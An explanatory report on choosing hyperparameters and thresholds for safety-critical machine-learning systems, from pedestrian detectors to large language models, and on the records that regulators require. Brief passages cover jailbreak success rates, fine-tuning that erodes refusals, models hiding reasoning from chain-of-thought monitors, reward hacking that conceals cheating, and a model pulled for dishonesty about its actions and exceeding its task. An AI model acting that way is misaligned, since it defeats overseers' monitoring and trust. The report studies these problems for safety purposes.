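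A developer who trains with many seeds and keeps the best model has tuned the seed. Suppose a setting produces models with an average true miss rate of 2.3% and a standard deviation of 0.2 points between seeds. The best of 20 models will have a miss rate of about 1.9%. If a test on new cases confirms that rate, the developer can release the model. But the developer can't claim that the setting meets a 2% limit, because a model retrained next year with the same setting will probably have a miss rate closer to 2.3%. If the 20 models' results differ only because of noise in the test, the chosen model is no better than the others.

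Repeating each setting with several seeds shows how much the results depend on the seed. Five seeds for each of 60 settings take 300 training runs. Searching with one seed and then running only the five best settings with four more seeds each takes 80, though it may miss a good setting that scored badly on its first seed. To compare two methods, Fregonara and colleagues suggest estimating how often one beats the other when the seed, the data split and the other sources of chance all vary. They describe 30 paired runs as the minimum, which is more than most teams could do for a large model.

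### Models that score the same but behave differently

An accurate test score may not be enough to choose a safe model. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. These models may rely on different features of the input, so they can behave differently when conditions change.

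Underspecification differs from a flaw in the data that affects every model. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, so any model that made the best possible use of those images would have relied on them, and retraining with a new seed would not have helped. With underspecification, some of the models with equally good test scores may behave well in use, but they cannot be identified from the test score.

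To detect the problem, D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in an arbitrary choice, such as the seed, and checked that they did equally well on ordinary test data. They then stress-tested the models, measuring performance in conditions that matter in use. If every model got worse by the same amount, the new conditions were just harder, but if some did much worse than others, the training process was underspecified. They found signs of underspecification in all the applications they examined, which included medical imaging, language processing and predictions from patient records.

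For a pedestrian detector, one stress test could measure the miss rate on night-time images alone. Another could add simulated fog to the whole test set. A third could change only the colour of a pedestrian's coat and check whether the detector still finds the person. If two candidates both miss 2% of pedestrians overall, but one misses 3% at night and the other 12%, a search based on the overall rate would not favour the safer one.

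Stress tests are therefore useful for choosing between candidates with equal scores, and the findings of D'Amour and colleagues suggest that selecting for the right behaviour doesn't have to reduce ordinary performance. But someone has to think of the relevant conditions and collect or simulate the cases. Small groups of cases also give noisy results. If only 50 images show pedestrians at night, one miss changes the miss rate by 2 percentage points. Once developers use a stress test to select a model, its result has the same selection bias as any other validation score, so they need separate cases of the same kind for the final check.

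### Comparisons that depend on the search

Teams also use tuning results to justify larger decisions, such as choosing one type of model over another, but the comparison can depend on how thoroughly they tuned each type. *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality* (Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) repeated part of a well-known comparison of models for data in tables. The original study had tried at most 30 settings per model under tight time limits and selected the best on a single validation set. In that study, a simple neural network had an average rank of 10.8, well behind the best model at 5.6.

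Tschalzev and colleagues tuned the same kind of network over 100 settings on the same 36 datasets. Its average rank was 6.1 with a single validation set and 2.1 with five-fold cross-validation, which put it ahead of every result from the original study. Only their own retuned XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, did better. Better selection may not explain all of the improvement from 6.1 to 2.1, because under cross-validation they also averaged the predictions of five trained models, which often improves accuracy by itself.

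The original study also looked for dataset features that predict whether neural networks or tree-based models do better. On these 36 datasets, the size of the rarest class had a correlation of −0.85 with the difference in performance between the two. After the better tuning, the correlation was 0.18. A developer who used the original finding to choose a model for a dataset with rare hazards would have relied on a pattern that came largely from poor tuning.

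A safety team that rejects a type of model because "it could not meet the limit" should report how many settings it tried, over what ranges, and how it chose among them. It can test the conclusion by giving the rejected type as many trials as the preferred one, over wider ranges. That could double the computing the search needs, so it makes most sense for decisions that would be hard to reverse.

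### Testing neighbouring values

If a loss weight of 19 meets the safety limit but 18 and 20 do not, the success at 19 may be luck, or the model may be unusually sensitive to the weight. Either is a reason to distrust the result. If all the weights from 15 to 25 meet the limit, the exact choice matters less and is easier to defend.

For a decision threshold, this check takes very little computation, because developers can store the model's scores and recount the errors at other thresholds. They should look at how quickly the misses increase as the threshold rises. If moving the threshold from 0.30 to 0.31 raises the miss rate from 1.9% to 2.6%, a small shift in the scores after deployment could push the miss rate above a 2% limit. For values that affect training, each nearby value requires a new training run. Trying one higher and one lower value for each of six hyperparameters takes 12 runs,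 or 60 with five seeds each, and does not cover changes to several hyperparameters at once.

Passing this check does not rule out selection bias. Neighbouring settings produce similar models, and developers usually test them on the same cases, so a lucky set of cases can make the whole range look safe.

### BRIDGE, a gate for model updates

Sunaryono combines several of these precautions in BRIDGE, a procedure for deciding whether to replace a model already in use. It addresses false improvements, which are updates that look better on validation data but do no better than the old model on new data. In the standard experiments, it trains the underlying models on 630 cases and uses another 1,800 to choose and judge an update, as follows:

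1. Divide the 1,800 cases into three parts.
2. Choose the best of 173 candidate updates on two parts, and compare it with the current model on the third. The candidates are different thresholds and mixtures of models.
3. Repeat until each part has served once for judging, and pool the results of the three comparisons.
4. Resample the pooled results 20,000 times to estimate how much the measured gain could vary by chance.
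5. Accept an update only if the 5th percentile of the gain is above 0.005, or half a percentage point. Choose the final version using all 1,800 cases.

Sunaryono scored the accepted updates on separate reference data. In five collections of tasks, between 12.5% and 25.6% of updates were false improvements under the simple rule of accepting any validation gain, compared with 0% to 1.7% under BRIDGE. Under the simple rule, 38% to 64% of updates with a validation gain of half a point or less were false improvements, compared with at most 4% of those with a gain above two points.

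Reserving part of the data to test the chosen update provides most of this benefit without BRIDGE. In the four collections where Sunaryono tried it, this kept false improvements to 3.2% or less. BRIDGE accepted 1.1 to 1.9 times as many updates from the same data as this method did, but it also turned down many good ones. In the collection of 11 new datasets, for every 100 decisions, the simple rule accepted about 60 updates with a real gain above half a point, and BRIDGE accepted about 25.

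The clinical evaluation used existing records for 12 prediction tasks from six sources, including mammograms, intensive care admissions and two US health surveys. Sunaryono ran each task 200 times and judged the updates by net benefit,

NB = TP/n − (FP/n) · p/(1 − p),

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among n patients. With p set at 0.2, one correctly flagged patient is worth four false alarms. Under the simple rule, 20.0% of accepted updates were false improvements, while none of the 1,199 updates that BRIDGE accepted was.

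This result is weaker than it looks. All the false improvements under the simple rule came from the two health surveys, and the difference across the six sources was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). The evaluation was also a second attempt, after an earlier run on the same tasks with a different measure had failed its criterion. Some of the gain came from replacing a default threshold of 0.5 that nobody had chosen for the clinical purpose. The accepted updates also raised the number of patients flagged from 98 to 386 per 1,000, adding about 91 true positives and 197 false ones. That is a clear improvement if one true positive is worth four false alarms, but a clinic might not have the staff to see almost four times as many patients.

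The evidence for hyperparameter tuning is even more limited. Sunaryono tested tuned models as proposed updates in 12 combinations of learning method and data collection. BRIDGE reduced the share of false improvements in all 12, but it met the formal criterion in only two because it rarely accepted a tuned update. Among other things, the criterion required the 95% upper bound on that share to be below 10%.

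Sunaryono also tested neighbouring values for BRIDGE itself. Changing the required gain to anything between 0.0025 and 0.01 altered the share of false improvements by less than 2 points in four collections. In one collection, however, two other changes made BRIDGE fail its criterion, one of which was training the underlying models on 1,000 cases instead of 630.

BRIDGE compares a new model with the old one but does not check either against a safety limit. An update that reduces a detector's miss rate from 4% to 3% could pass the gate even though the new rate exceeds a 2% limit.

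## How are safety-relevant settings chosen for large language models?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text (pretraining) and is then trained further to answer requests. The usual tuning loop is impractical at this scale because a full training run costs too much to repeat.

The requirements are also harder to measure. A stop sign is either detected or missed, but "refuses to give dangerous help" needs a judge and a definition of "dangerous". A model can meet that requirement by refusing everything, so developers also have to count false refusals, in which the model turns down a harmless request. The judge is often another language model, and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) warns that different judges may disagree about the same text. A team that changes its judge between two rounds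 of tuning may therefore measure an improvement when the model has not improved.

Engineers derived the limits for a lane detector or an airport sign detector from the hazards of one system. A language model may both write software and answer medical questions, and a question about drug doses can be routine from a nurse but alarming from someone in distress, so no single error rate covers all its uses. Developers therefore have to fix some values, such as the learning rate, for everyone, but can adjust others, such as the threshold of a safety filter, for each use.

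### Carrying settings over from smaller runs

Farzaneh and Simeone explain that developers of extremely large models typically use scaling laws to translate the best choices for small models into good choices for large ones. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a series of small runs, that relates model size or the amount of computation to some result.

Suppose a team tries several learning rates on models with 100 million, 400 million and 1.6 billion weights, and the best values are 0.002, 0.001 and 0.0005. The best rate halves each time the model grows fourfold, so it is inversely proportional to the square root of model size. Extending this pattern three more fourfold steps, to a model 64 times larger than the last one, gives 0.0000625, a value the team has never tried at that size. If the small runs were noisy and the rate falls with the 0.4th power of size instead, the best value is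 about 0.000095, or 50% higher.

Such predictions can work well for the training loss. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report describes predicting the model's final loss from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. But the loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it contains little information about how a model responds to a dangerous request. A small model may give harmless answers only because it doesn't know enough to give harmful ones, so its refusal rate is a poor guide to how a more knowledgeable model will respond.

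Some safety properties may even get worse as the loss improves. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this chain of thought for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two indirect measures of how well this monitoring can work. The first is how capable a model is without writing out its reasoning, since a model that can solve a problem silently can omit the steps that would reveal bad intentions. The second is how well a model can control what it writes in its chain of thought. Lower perplexity in the pretrained model improved silent reasoning, and reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over the chain of thought. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they scale. Perplexity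 is a simple function of the training loss, so a developer who picks settings for the lowest loss may also be making the model harder to monitor.

Developers can measure a safety property at several model sizes to check whether it changes with size, then measure it again on saved copies of the large model during training. They may still find a problem only at the end. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on honesty about its own actions and on asking permission before going beyond its task. OpenAI cancelled the release but hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, which would avoid repeating the most expensive stage of training.

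### The weight β in preference training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the language model to produce answers with high predicted reward, while a penalty discourages it from moving far from a reference model, usually the version they started with. If x is a request, y an answer, r the reward, π the model in training and π_ref the reference model, training maximises

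E[r(x, y)] − β · E[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))].

The second average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two models' answers differ. The hyperparameter β sets the price of that difference. The best possible solution is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

so training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(d/β), where d is the difference in their rewards.

In an invented example, the model can refuse a dangerous request or comply with it, and the reference model complies 20% of the time. The table shows how often the trained model complies if the rewards for refusing and complying differ by 1.

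| Reward model | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly prefers the refusal | 20% | 8% | 0.5% |
| Wrongly prefers the harmful answer | 20% | 40% | 93% |

A low β makes the model follow the reward model closely, including its mistakes, while a high β limits the damage from those mistakes but preserves any unsafe behavior in the reference model. The right value depends on how reliable the reward model is, which developers can't judge from the reward alone. They can train with several values of β and have people rate samples of the answers. If the predicted reward keeps rising as β falls while the human ratings get worse, β is too low. Each value requires another reinforcement learning run, so developers may again search on a smaller model and use the chosen β for the larger one, although the larger model may be better at exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

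The value of β also means little without the scale of the rewards. If all the rewards double, β must double too to give the same result. A developer who copies β = 0.1 from a project whose reward model uses a different scale has therefore not copied the balance between reward and penalty. The divergence between the trained model and the reference model is easier to compare across projects when reported.

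### Balancing helpfulness and harmlessness

A single reward model has to combine helpfulness and harmlessness in one score, and the balance then depends on which comparisons people made and how they weighed the two. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, separates them. People compare answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The first set of comparisons trains a reward model R, and the second trains a cost model C, whose score is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. Training then aims to

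maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0,

where d is a constant that makes the limit stricter as it rises. The program enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, as in the constrained training described earlier.

However, the limit applies to the average cost, so a model can meet it despite serious failures. If 95 of 100 answers have a cost of −1 and the other five have a cost of +10, the average is −0.45. With d = 0, the model meets the limit even though one answer in 20 is badly harmful. Raising d to 0.5 would make the model fail. But cost scores have no natural unit, so a hazard analysis cannot give a value for d directly. Developers would have to train at a few values of d, have people count the harmful answers at each, and keep the models that meet a limit on that count.

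The average also depends on the requests used in training. If half of them are dangerous, the multiplier will respond to a very different mix of requests from the one the model receives in ordinary use.

### Fine-tuning and the loss of safety behaviour

Companies often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on their own examples, such as medical notes or customer emails. Fine-tuning takes little enough computing that they can repeat it with different settings and compare the results, as in ordinary tuning. But whoever chooses the settings may check only accuracy on the new task, while the same training weakens the model's refusals. Researchers usually measure this weakening by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that draw a harmful answer.

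*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tracks the attack success rate over many epochs, or passes through the fine-tuning data. When the data were harmful, the rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 1.5% before fine-tuning to nearly 100% within 20 epochs. Several defences delayed the rise, but none prevented it. On harmless mathematics and programming data, the rise was milder, and task accuracy generally kept improving. A rule that stops training when accuracy levels off would therefore let safety keep declining.

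Experiments have produced conflicting results on how the number of epochs affects harmfulness. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* cites one 2024 study in which harmfulness fell slightly between one and five epochs and another in which it tended to rise. Researchers usually run such experiments only once, with fixed settings, because of the cost. The number of epochs also does not fully describe how much training a model received. With 10,000 examples and three epochs, a batch size of 16 gives 1,875 updates to the weights, while a batch size of 64 gives about 469, so two studies that both report "three epochs" may have changed their models by very different amounts.

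The learning rate also affects how much fine-tuning damages safety. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on parts of a general instruction dataset, ranked by how much each was expected to damage safety. Smaller learning rates did less damage. At a rate of 0.00001, the model trained on the riskiest part had an attack success rate of 13.9%. This was substantially lower than at higher learning rates, but attacks still succeeded for about one harmful request in seven. The riskier parts of the data did more damage at every learning rate tested, so removing risky examples may help a team that needs a higher rate.

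*DataRx* (2026) found that higher learning rates gave better accuracy on most tasks, and that a low rate does not always preserve safety behaviour. A Mistral model, which had the weakest safety training of those tested, lost much of its safety behaviour even at 0.00002. *DataRx* suggests that earlier studies may have underestimated the risk because they used cautious learning rates and models with stronger initial safety. Evidence that a rate preserved refusals in one model is therefore weak support for using it in another.

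Another approach makes safety depend less on the learning rate. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) tested adaptive regularisation, a penalty whose strength changes during training, on a Qwen model with about 3 billion weights fine-tuned with harmful data. The attack success rate stayed low at four learning rates between 0.0002 and 0.0000002. The result at 0.0002 is the most informative, since the lowest rate may hardly change the model even without the penalty. The experiment covered only this model, so a team with a different model would still have to test its own settings.

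A team can save a copy of the model after each epoch and measure its task accuracy, attack success rate and false refusals. Suppose the limit on the attack success rate is 5%, and three successive copies have accuracies of 70%, 76% and 79% and attack success rates of 2%, 4% and 9%. The team should keep the second copy because it is the most accurate one within the limit, even though the third is three points more accurate. Because the team used these measurements to choose the copy, it then needs to check the copy's attack success rate on a new set of harmful requests.

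### Decoding temperature

A language model gives each possible next word a score z. The temperature T controls how the program turns these scores into probabilities:

P(word i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T), summed over all possible words j.

Low temperatures concentrate the probability on the highest-scoring words.

Suppose a model can begin its reply to a dangerous request in only two ways, and at a temperature of 1 it begins by refusing 99% of the time and by complying 1% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, it begins by complying about 0.01% of the time, and at a temperature of 2, about 9%. But a lower temperature is not always safer, because if complying is the more likely opening, lowering the temperature makes it even more likely.

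A safety test should therefore use the same temperature as the released product. If a developer tests the model in this example by always taking the likeliest word, it will record no harmful openings, while 10,000 users who send the same request at T = 1 will receive about 100. If customers can set the temperature, the developer has to test the whole allowed range. The effect may be modest in practice. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports that the choice between random sampling and always taking the likeliest word has had less impact on harmfulness than other settings, though it calls for more research.

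Developers can try many temperatures without retraining the model. Once they have decided which answers count as harmful, they can use Learn then Test to certify a temperature in the same way as a prompt template.

### The threshold of a safety classifier

Many developers add a safety classifier, a separate model that scores requests or answers and blocks those above a threshold.

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a team at Anthropic tested such classifiers against 10,000 artificial attempts to get dangerous help from a model. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the share of refusals in a sample of ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, which was small enough to be due to chance, and increased the computation required by 23.7%. An earlier prototype had resisted attacks well but refused too many harmless requests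 to be practical.

When real attacks are rare, even a small rise in the false refusal rate means refusing many harmless conversations for each attack stopped. Suppose 10 of every million conversations contain an attack like those in the test. The classifiers would stop about 8 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. If the rise of 0.38 points is real, they would also refuse about 3,800 more harmless conversations, or more than 450 for every attack stopped. That tradeoff is reasonable if a successful attack could help someone build a weapon, but not if it produces an insult. A developer can therefore justify different thresholds for different subjects, each based on the harm it is meant to prevent.

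Monitors that watch models during training also use thresholds. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends monitoring with high recall and urgent alerts that go to a person on call and can automatically pause a run. Recall falls in practice if staff respond to false alarms by ignoring alerts or raising the threshold, so the choice of threshold should account for how many alerts they can investigate.

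### Numerical precision

Developers quantise a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, which lowers their precision. Eight bits allow 256 values, four allow 16, and two allow 4. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* cites experiments from 2024 in which 2-bit versions were more vulnerable to harmful requests than 4-bit or 8-bit versions. A safety result for the original model therefore may not apply to a compressed version.

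Standard benchmarks may miss the damage caused by running a model at lower numerical precision. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that one 8-bit version of its largest model performed well on these benchmarks but occasionally produced corrupted answers. Meta found it more useful to compare a reward model's scores for 100,000 answers generated at each precision. To check a safety requirement, developers could make the same comparison using responses to harmful requests and examine the worst ones separately, since a few bad responses barely change the average.

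### What developers disclose

Developers publish far more about how their models perform than about the values they chose. System cards, the documents released with new models, mainly report test results and safeguards. The GPT-4 report withheld the model's size and training method, citing competition and safety. Meta disclosed more about Llama 3, including a learning rate of 0.00001 for fine-tuning and a β of 0.1 for a later stage of preference training. Meta said it chose the fine-tuning settings because they worked well across different rounds and mixtures of data. An outside assessor can copy those values but cannot tell which others Meta tried or whether "well" included safety.

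OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because models are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of the finished model. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, describes how the review would work. A second team member looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissent, to which the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run.

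One of the guidelines is that automated graders, the programs that score a model's work during reinforcement learning, should not see its chain of thought. If a grader lowers the score whenever the reasoning mentions cheating, the model can raise its score by continuing to cheat without mentioning it. The monitors would then lose the evidence they rely on. The grader's access is easier to audit than β, because an assessor can inspect what the grader received without running experiments.

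Training runs can break a written rule. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's disclosure that graders had access to the chain of thought during some training of recent models, and notes that Anthropic had made the same mistake. Redwood, an outside AI safety research organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which presented evidence that the accident had not damaged monitorability. Redwood could examine that claim because OpenAI disclosed both the mistake and its evidence.

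In thezvi's outline, the guidelines include dataset reviews and the tuning of graders, but nothing on how to justify a learning rate or β. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. These reviews assess a model and its safeguards together, so a model could pass without anyone explaining why β was 0.1 and not 0.2. That may be acceptable if the tests of the finished model are strong, but because safety behaviour is hard to measure, the reasons for the training choices are more valuable as evidence.

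### Which parts of AMLAS still apply

Paterson and colleagues wrote the 2025 version of AMLAS mainly for traditional models, but much of its reasoning does not depend on the type of model. A safety claim still holds only for a stated context, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) keeps that condition for frontier AI safety cases.

A hospital that uses a general-purpose model can supply that context. It can identify the hazards of a task like summarising patient notes, derive limits from those hazards, and tune the values it controls, such as the prompt, the temperature and the point at which a doctor takes over. The model's developer can't foresee every such use, but it can make a narrower argument about its own training run. In that case, the context is a sandbox without live internet access, and the hazards include the model escaping the sandbox.

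The separation of data also still applies, so whoever selects β or a classifier threshold should not see the requests used for the final check. This separation is harder to ensure when the training text comes from the web, because it may contain published tests. Developers can still compare several candidate models when fine-tuning or setting thresholds, but not when they can afford only one pretraining run. For that run, the development log matters more than it does for a stop-sign detector. An assessor who doubts the detector's learning rate can ask for a few more training runs, but the records of earlier, smaller runs may be the only evidence for the large model's rate.

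## What should be recorded about a tuning decision, and who requires it?

AMLAS requires developers to keep a model development log in which they document and justify their key training decisions, including the choice of software, and explain how each decision affects the model's performance or robustness. In one sample entry, the developers set a decision threshold to x so that the model produced fewer than y false positives on the development data.

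This entry gives a value, a purpose and a source of data. It leaves out where the limit y came from, how many thresholds the developers tried, and how many real cases the model missed at x. The missed cases matter most, because developers can meet any limit on false positives by raising the threshold far enough, even if the model then misses many real cases. The sample entry on early stopping also gives no reason for waiting ten iterations instead of five. Another sample says the developers penalised the number of neurons to get the simplest model that met the safety requirements, but omits the size of the penalty.

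Paterson and colleagues want developers to log what they decide at each decision point and why. In their stop-sign example, the developers might start from a network used in an autonomous truck because they believe the truck's surroundings are similar enough that reusing the network will speed up training without compromising safety. They log each training technique, their reason for choosing it, and the improvement they observed. If they combine techniques in a new way, they also have to show that the combination works as well as expected. The belief about the truck is plausible but untested, and logging it lets an assessor ask for a comparison with a model that started from other weights.

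Developers make some tuning decisions to reduce cost or increase speed rather than to improve safety. Paterson and colleagues accept these decisions if the developers show that the model can still meet its safety requirements.

The log also helps the developers. When ordinary software fails a test, a programmer can usually trace the fault to particular lines of code, but when a model fails, developers have few clues about what to change. A record of what helped earlier candidates narrows the options. AMLAS calls for a second log, in which the verification team documents how it kept its data away from the developers, and an assessor needs both.

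### A full entry for one threshold

Suppose a company builds an automatic braking system for a small goods vehicle that shares a yard with warehouse staff. A detector scores short video clips for the presence of a pedestrian, and the vehicle brakes when the score is above a threshold. A weak log entry would be "Threshold set to 0.30". The following invented entry records the same decision in full.

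| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirements served | Miss at most 2% of pedestrians in the vehicle's path, shown with 95% confidence. Brake on at most 4% of clips without a pedestrian. Both limits come from version 3 of the hazard analysis. |
| Alternatives and range | 21 thresholds from 0.10 to 0.50, in steps of 0.02. Outside this range, an earlier prototype broke one of the limits by a wide margin. |
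| Data and code | Model 17, code version a41f. Validation set 7 has 4,000 clips with a pedestrian and 4,000 without. Test set 3 has 3,000 of each. |
| Seeds | Model 17 used seed 1. The team trained four copies with other seeds, only to measure variation. At 0.30, the five models missed between 1.3% and 2.2% of pedestrians in the validation set. |
| Trials, including failures | 46 in all: 21 thresholds each on models 12 and 17, plus 0.30 on the four copies. On model 12, no threshold satisfied the selection rule. |
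| Selection rule | The highest threshold that misses at most 1.5% of pedestrians in the validation set and meets the limit on false braking. The team wrote this rule on 3 March, two days before it scored either model. |
| Result | Validation: 56 of 4,000 pedestrians missed (1.4%), false braking 3.4%. Test, run once: 42 of 3,000 missed (1.4%, with a 95% upper limit of 1.8%), false braking 3.5%. |
| Neighbouring values | On validation data, 0.28 gives 1.2% missed and 3.9% false braking, and 0.32 gives 1.7% and 3.0%. |
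| Known trade-offs | In the test set, the model missed 13 of 500 pedestrians at night (2.6%). Vehicles drive at walking pace after dark until the team has more night footage. |
| Approval | A safety engineer from outside the tuning team, 12 March. The yard manager accepted the rate of false braking. |

The date of the selection rule matters because a team that has seen the scores can find a reason for almost any value. At 0.32, the model missed 1.7% of pedestrians in the validation set, also below 2%, and braked falsely less often. A team writing its rule afterwards could easily have defended that choice. But the same miss rate on the test set would be 51 misses in 3,000, with an upper limit of about 2.1%, so the company could not have shown that it met the requirement.

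The entry justifies a threshold of 0.30 only for model 17. One copy of the model, trained in the same way but with a different random seed, missed 2.2% of pedestrians at that threshold.

A tuning record needs version numbers for the data as well as the code. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson note in *Sufficiency of the learning process* that developers may move cases between the training and validation sets from one iteration to the next. If developers record only "the validation set", readers may not know which version they used, and so can't repeat the measurement or check whether the model had trained on some of the cases in it.

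The safety engineer needs the night-time figure to judge whether walking pace is enough protection, and a later manager who wants to lift the speed restriction can use it to see why the restriction exists. A team that wanted a quick approval might prefer to leave the figure out because it is unwelcome.

### What tracking software captures

Experiment-tracking tools such as MLflow and Weights & Biases can fill in much of the entry automatically. They save a record of each training run, which can include its hyperparameters, seed, code version, software environment and scores. They are more reliable than people, who make mistakes when copying results by hand and tend to leave out failed runs.

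Tracking software can store the value 0.30 and the time of the run, but someone has to write down why the hazard analysis allows 2% of pedestrians to be missed and why the search stopped at 0.50. The software can also undercount trials, because a developer can try twenty thresholds on a model's saved scores in a spreadsheet without starting a new run, and because people can delete runs.

It makes sense for the team to write the requirement, the range and the selection rule before the search, and for the software to add the scores and versions afterwards. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives similar advice to engineers choosing a statistical method to check whether their data are representative. It recommends setting the requirements for the method first, to avoid confirmation bias and justifications made up afterwards.

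Records of the reasons for decisions also remain available after the people who made them leave. The appliedAI Institute points out that explanations of design decisions help new engineers learn a project and let the team reconsider central decisions later. In the yard example, an engineer who joins after two years could see that the target was set at 1.5% instead of 2% to leave a margin, not by mistake.

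### What researchers disclose

Researchers seem to report the values they chose much more often than how they found them. *Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) examined 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 conference on language processing. About 74% gave the best hyperparameter values, but only 14% described the search strategy, 10% the number of trials and 8% the range of values searched. Readers of most of these papers could copy the final settings but could not tell how much luck went into choosing them.

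Recording hyperparameter values may help others reproduce the work, even without an explanation of how the values were chosen. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to reproduce 255 papers without using the original code and succeeded with 63.5%. Papers that specified their hyperparameters were more likely to be reproducible, although this may be because careful researchers report everything better.

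Both studies predate recent reporting rules. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, now uses a checklist to ask researchers whether they have specified their hyperparameters and how they chose them. A research paper also serves a different purpose from a safety file, which can contain confidential material. The figures are therefore better evidence of researchers' habits than of what regulators receive.

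### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to include some of these records in their technical documentation, the contents of which are listed on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page. The description of the design must include the key choices with their rationale and assumptions, what the system is designed to optimise for, and "the relevance of the different parameters". It must also cover any trade-offs the provider made when choosing technical solutions to comply with the Act.

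The annex does not define "parameters". The word could mean the model's weights, its hyperparameters or the input variables, and "relevance" suggests an explanation of what a parameter does, not necessarily its value. On a narrow reading, the company in the yard example could explain that a threshold controls the balance between missed pedestrians and false braking without stating that it chose 0.30. That reading is more plausible for a learning rate than for a threshold, where it would be hard to defend because an authority could not interpret the test results without knowing the threshold's value.

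Annex IV also requires providers to describe their validation and testing procedures, data and metrics, explain why the metrics are appropriate, and supply test logs and reports dated and signed by the responsible people. The list does not mention the number of settings tried, the candidates that failed or the date of the selection rule. A provider could therefore meet the wording by giving reasons for the final choice and still leave out the information needed to judge how likely that choice was to pass by luck.

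The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that providers must keep the documentation up to date throughout the system's life, and that it is a key part of the conformity assessment, which checks whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The duty does not apply yet, because an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported. The earlier date is for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

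Annex XI of the Act sets similar duties for general-purpose models, including large language models. Their providers must document the training process, the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, what the model is designed to optimise for, and the relevance of the parameters. These obligations have applied since 2 August 2025. For a model like those in the previous section, the documentation should include some explanation of β or the learning rate if it was a key design choice, but the annex does not set a required level of detail. Providers give the documentation to the authorities on request and do not have to publish it.

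### Aviation

EASA goes into more detail about training in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, which lists objectives for companies seeking approval for an AI-based system. Under objective LM-02, the applicant should set requirements for the learning process, including the "hyper-parameters and parameters identification and setting", the choice of loss function and its link to the performance metrics, and how the training program initialises the model. The applicant should also describe in its planning documents how it selected and validated these requirements.

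Developers write the planning documents before training, but EASA also expects them to change the hyperparameters and retrain until the model performs well enough, so the plan cannot contain all the final values. A developer could state in the plan the range of values to try and the rule for choosing among them, then log each departure from the plan.

Several later objectives correspond to items in the yard entry:

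- LM-05 calls for the training curves and the results on validation data.
- LM-06 covers changes after training, such as quantisation, and their effect on the model's behaviour.
- LM-07 requires evidence that the training process is reproducible.
- LM-11 requires an analysis of how stable the learning algorithm is, and EASA names random initialisation and hyperparameter tuning as possible sources of instability.

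The four copies of model 17 would be useful evidence for LM-07 and LM-11. But one of the five models missed more than 2% of pedestrians at the chosen threshold, so the company would have to either explain that it selects a new threshold for each trained model or find a training setting whose results vary less.

EASA also warns that changing the training settings in response to a poor test result may invalidate the test data. An assessor can check for this only if the log lists every use of that data. A team that records "Test, run once" should be able to support the claim with access records.

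The concept paper is guidance, but EASA is turning it into rules. The terms of reference for the rulemaking task, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02. In November 2025, EASA published a first proposal, 2025-07, with detailed specifications that it describes as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Act leaves aviation largely to its own safety rules, so for aircraft these specifications matter more than Annex IV. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, a second proposal planned for 2026 would add the framework to the regulations for each area of aviation.

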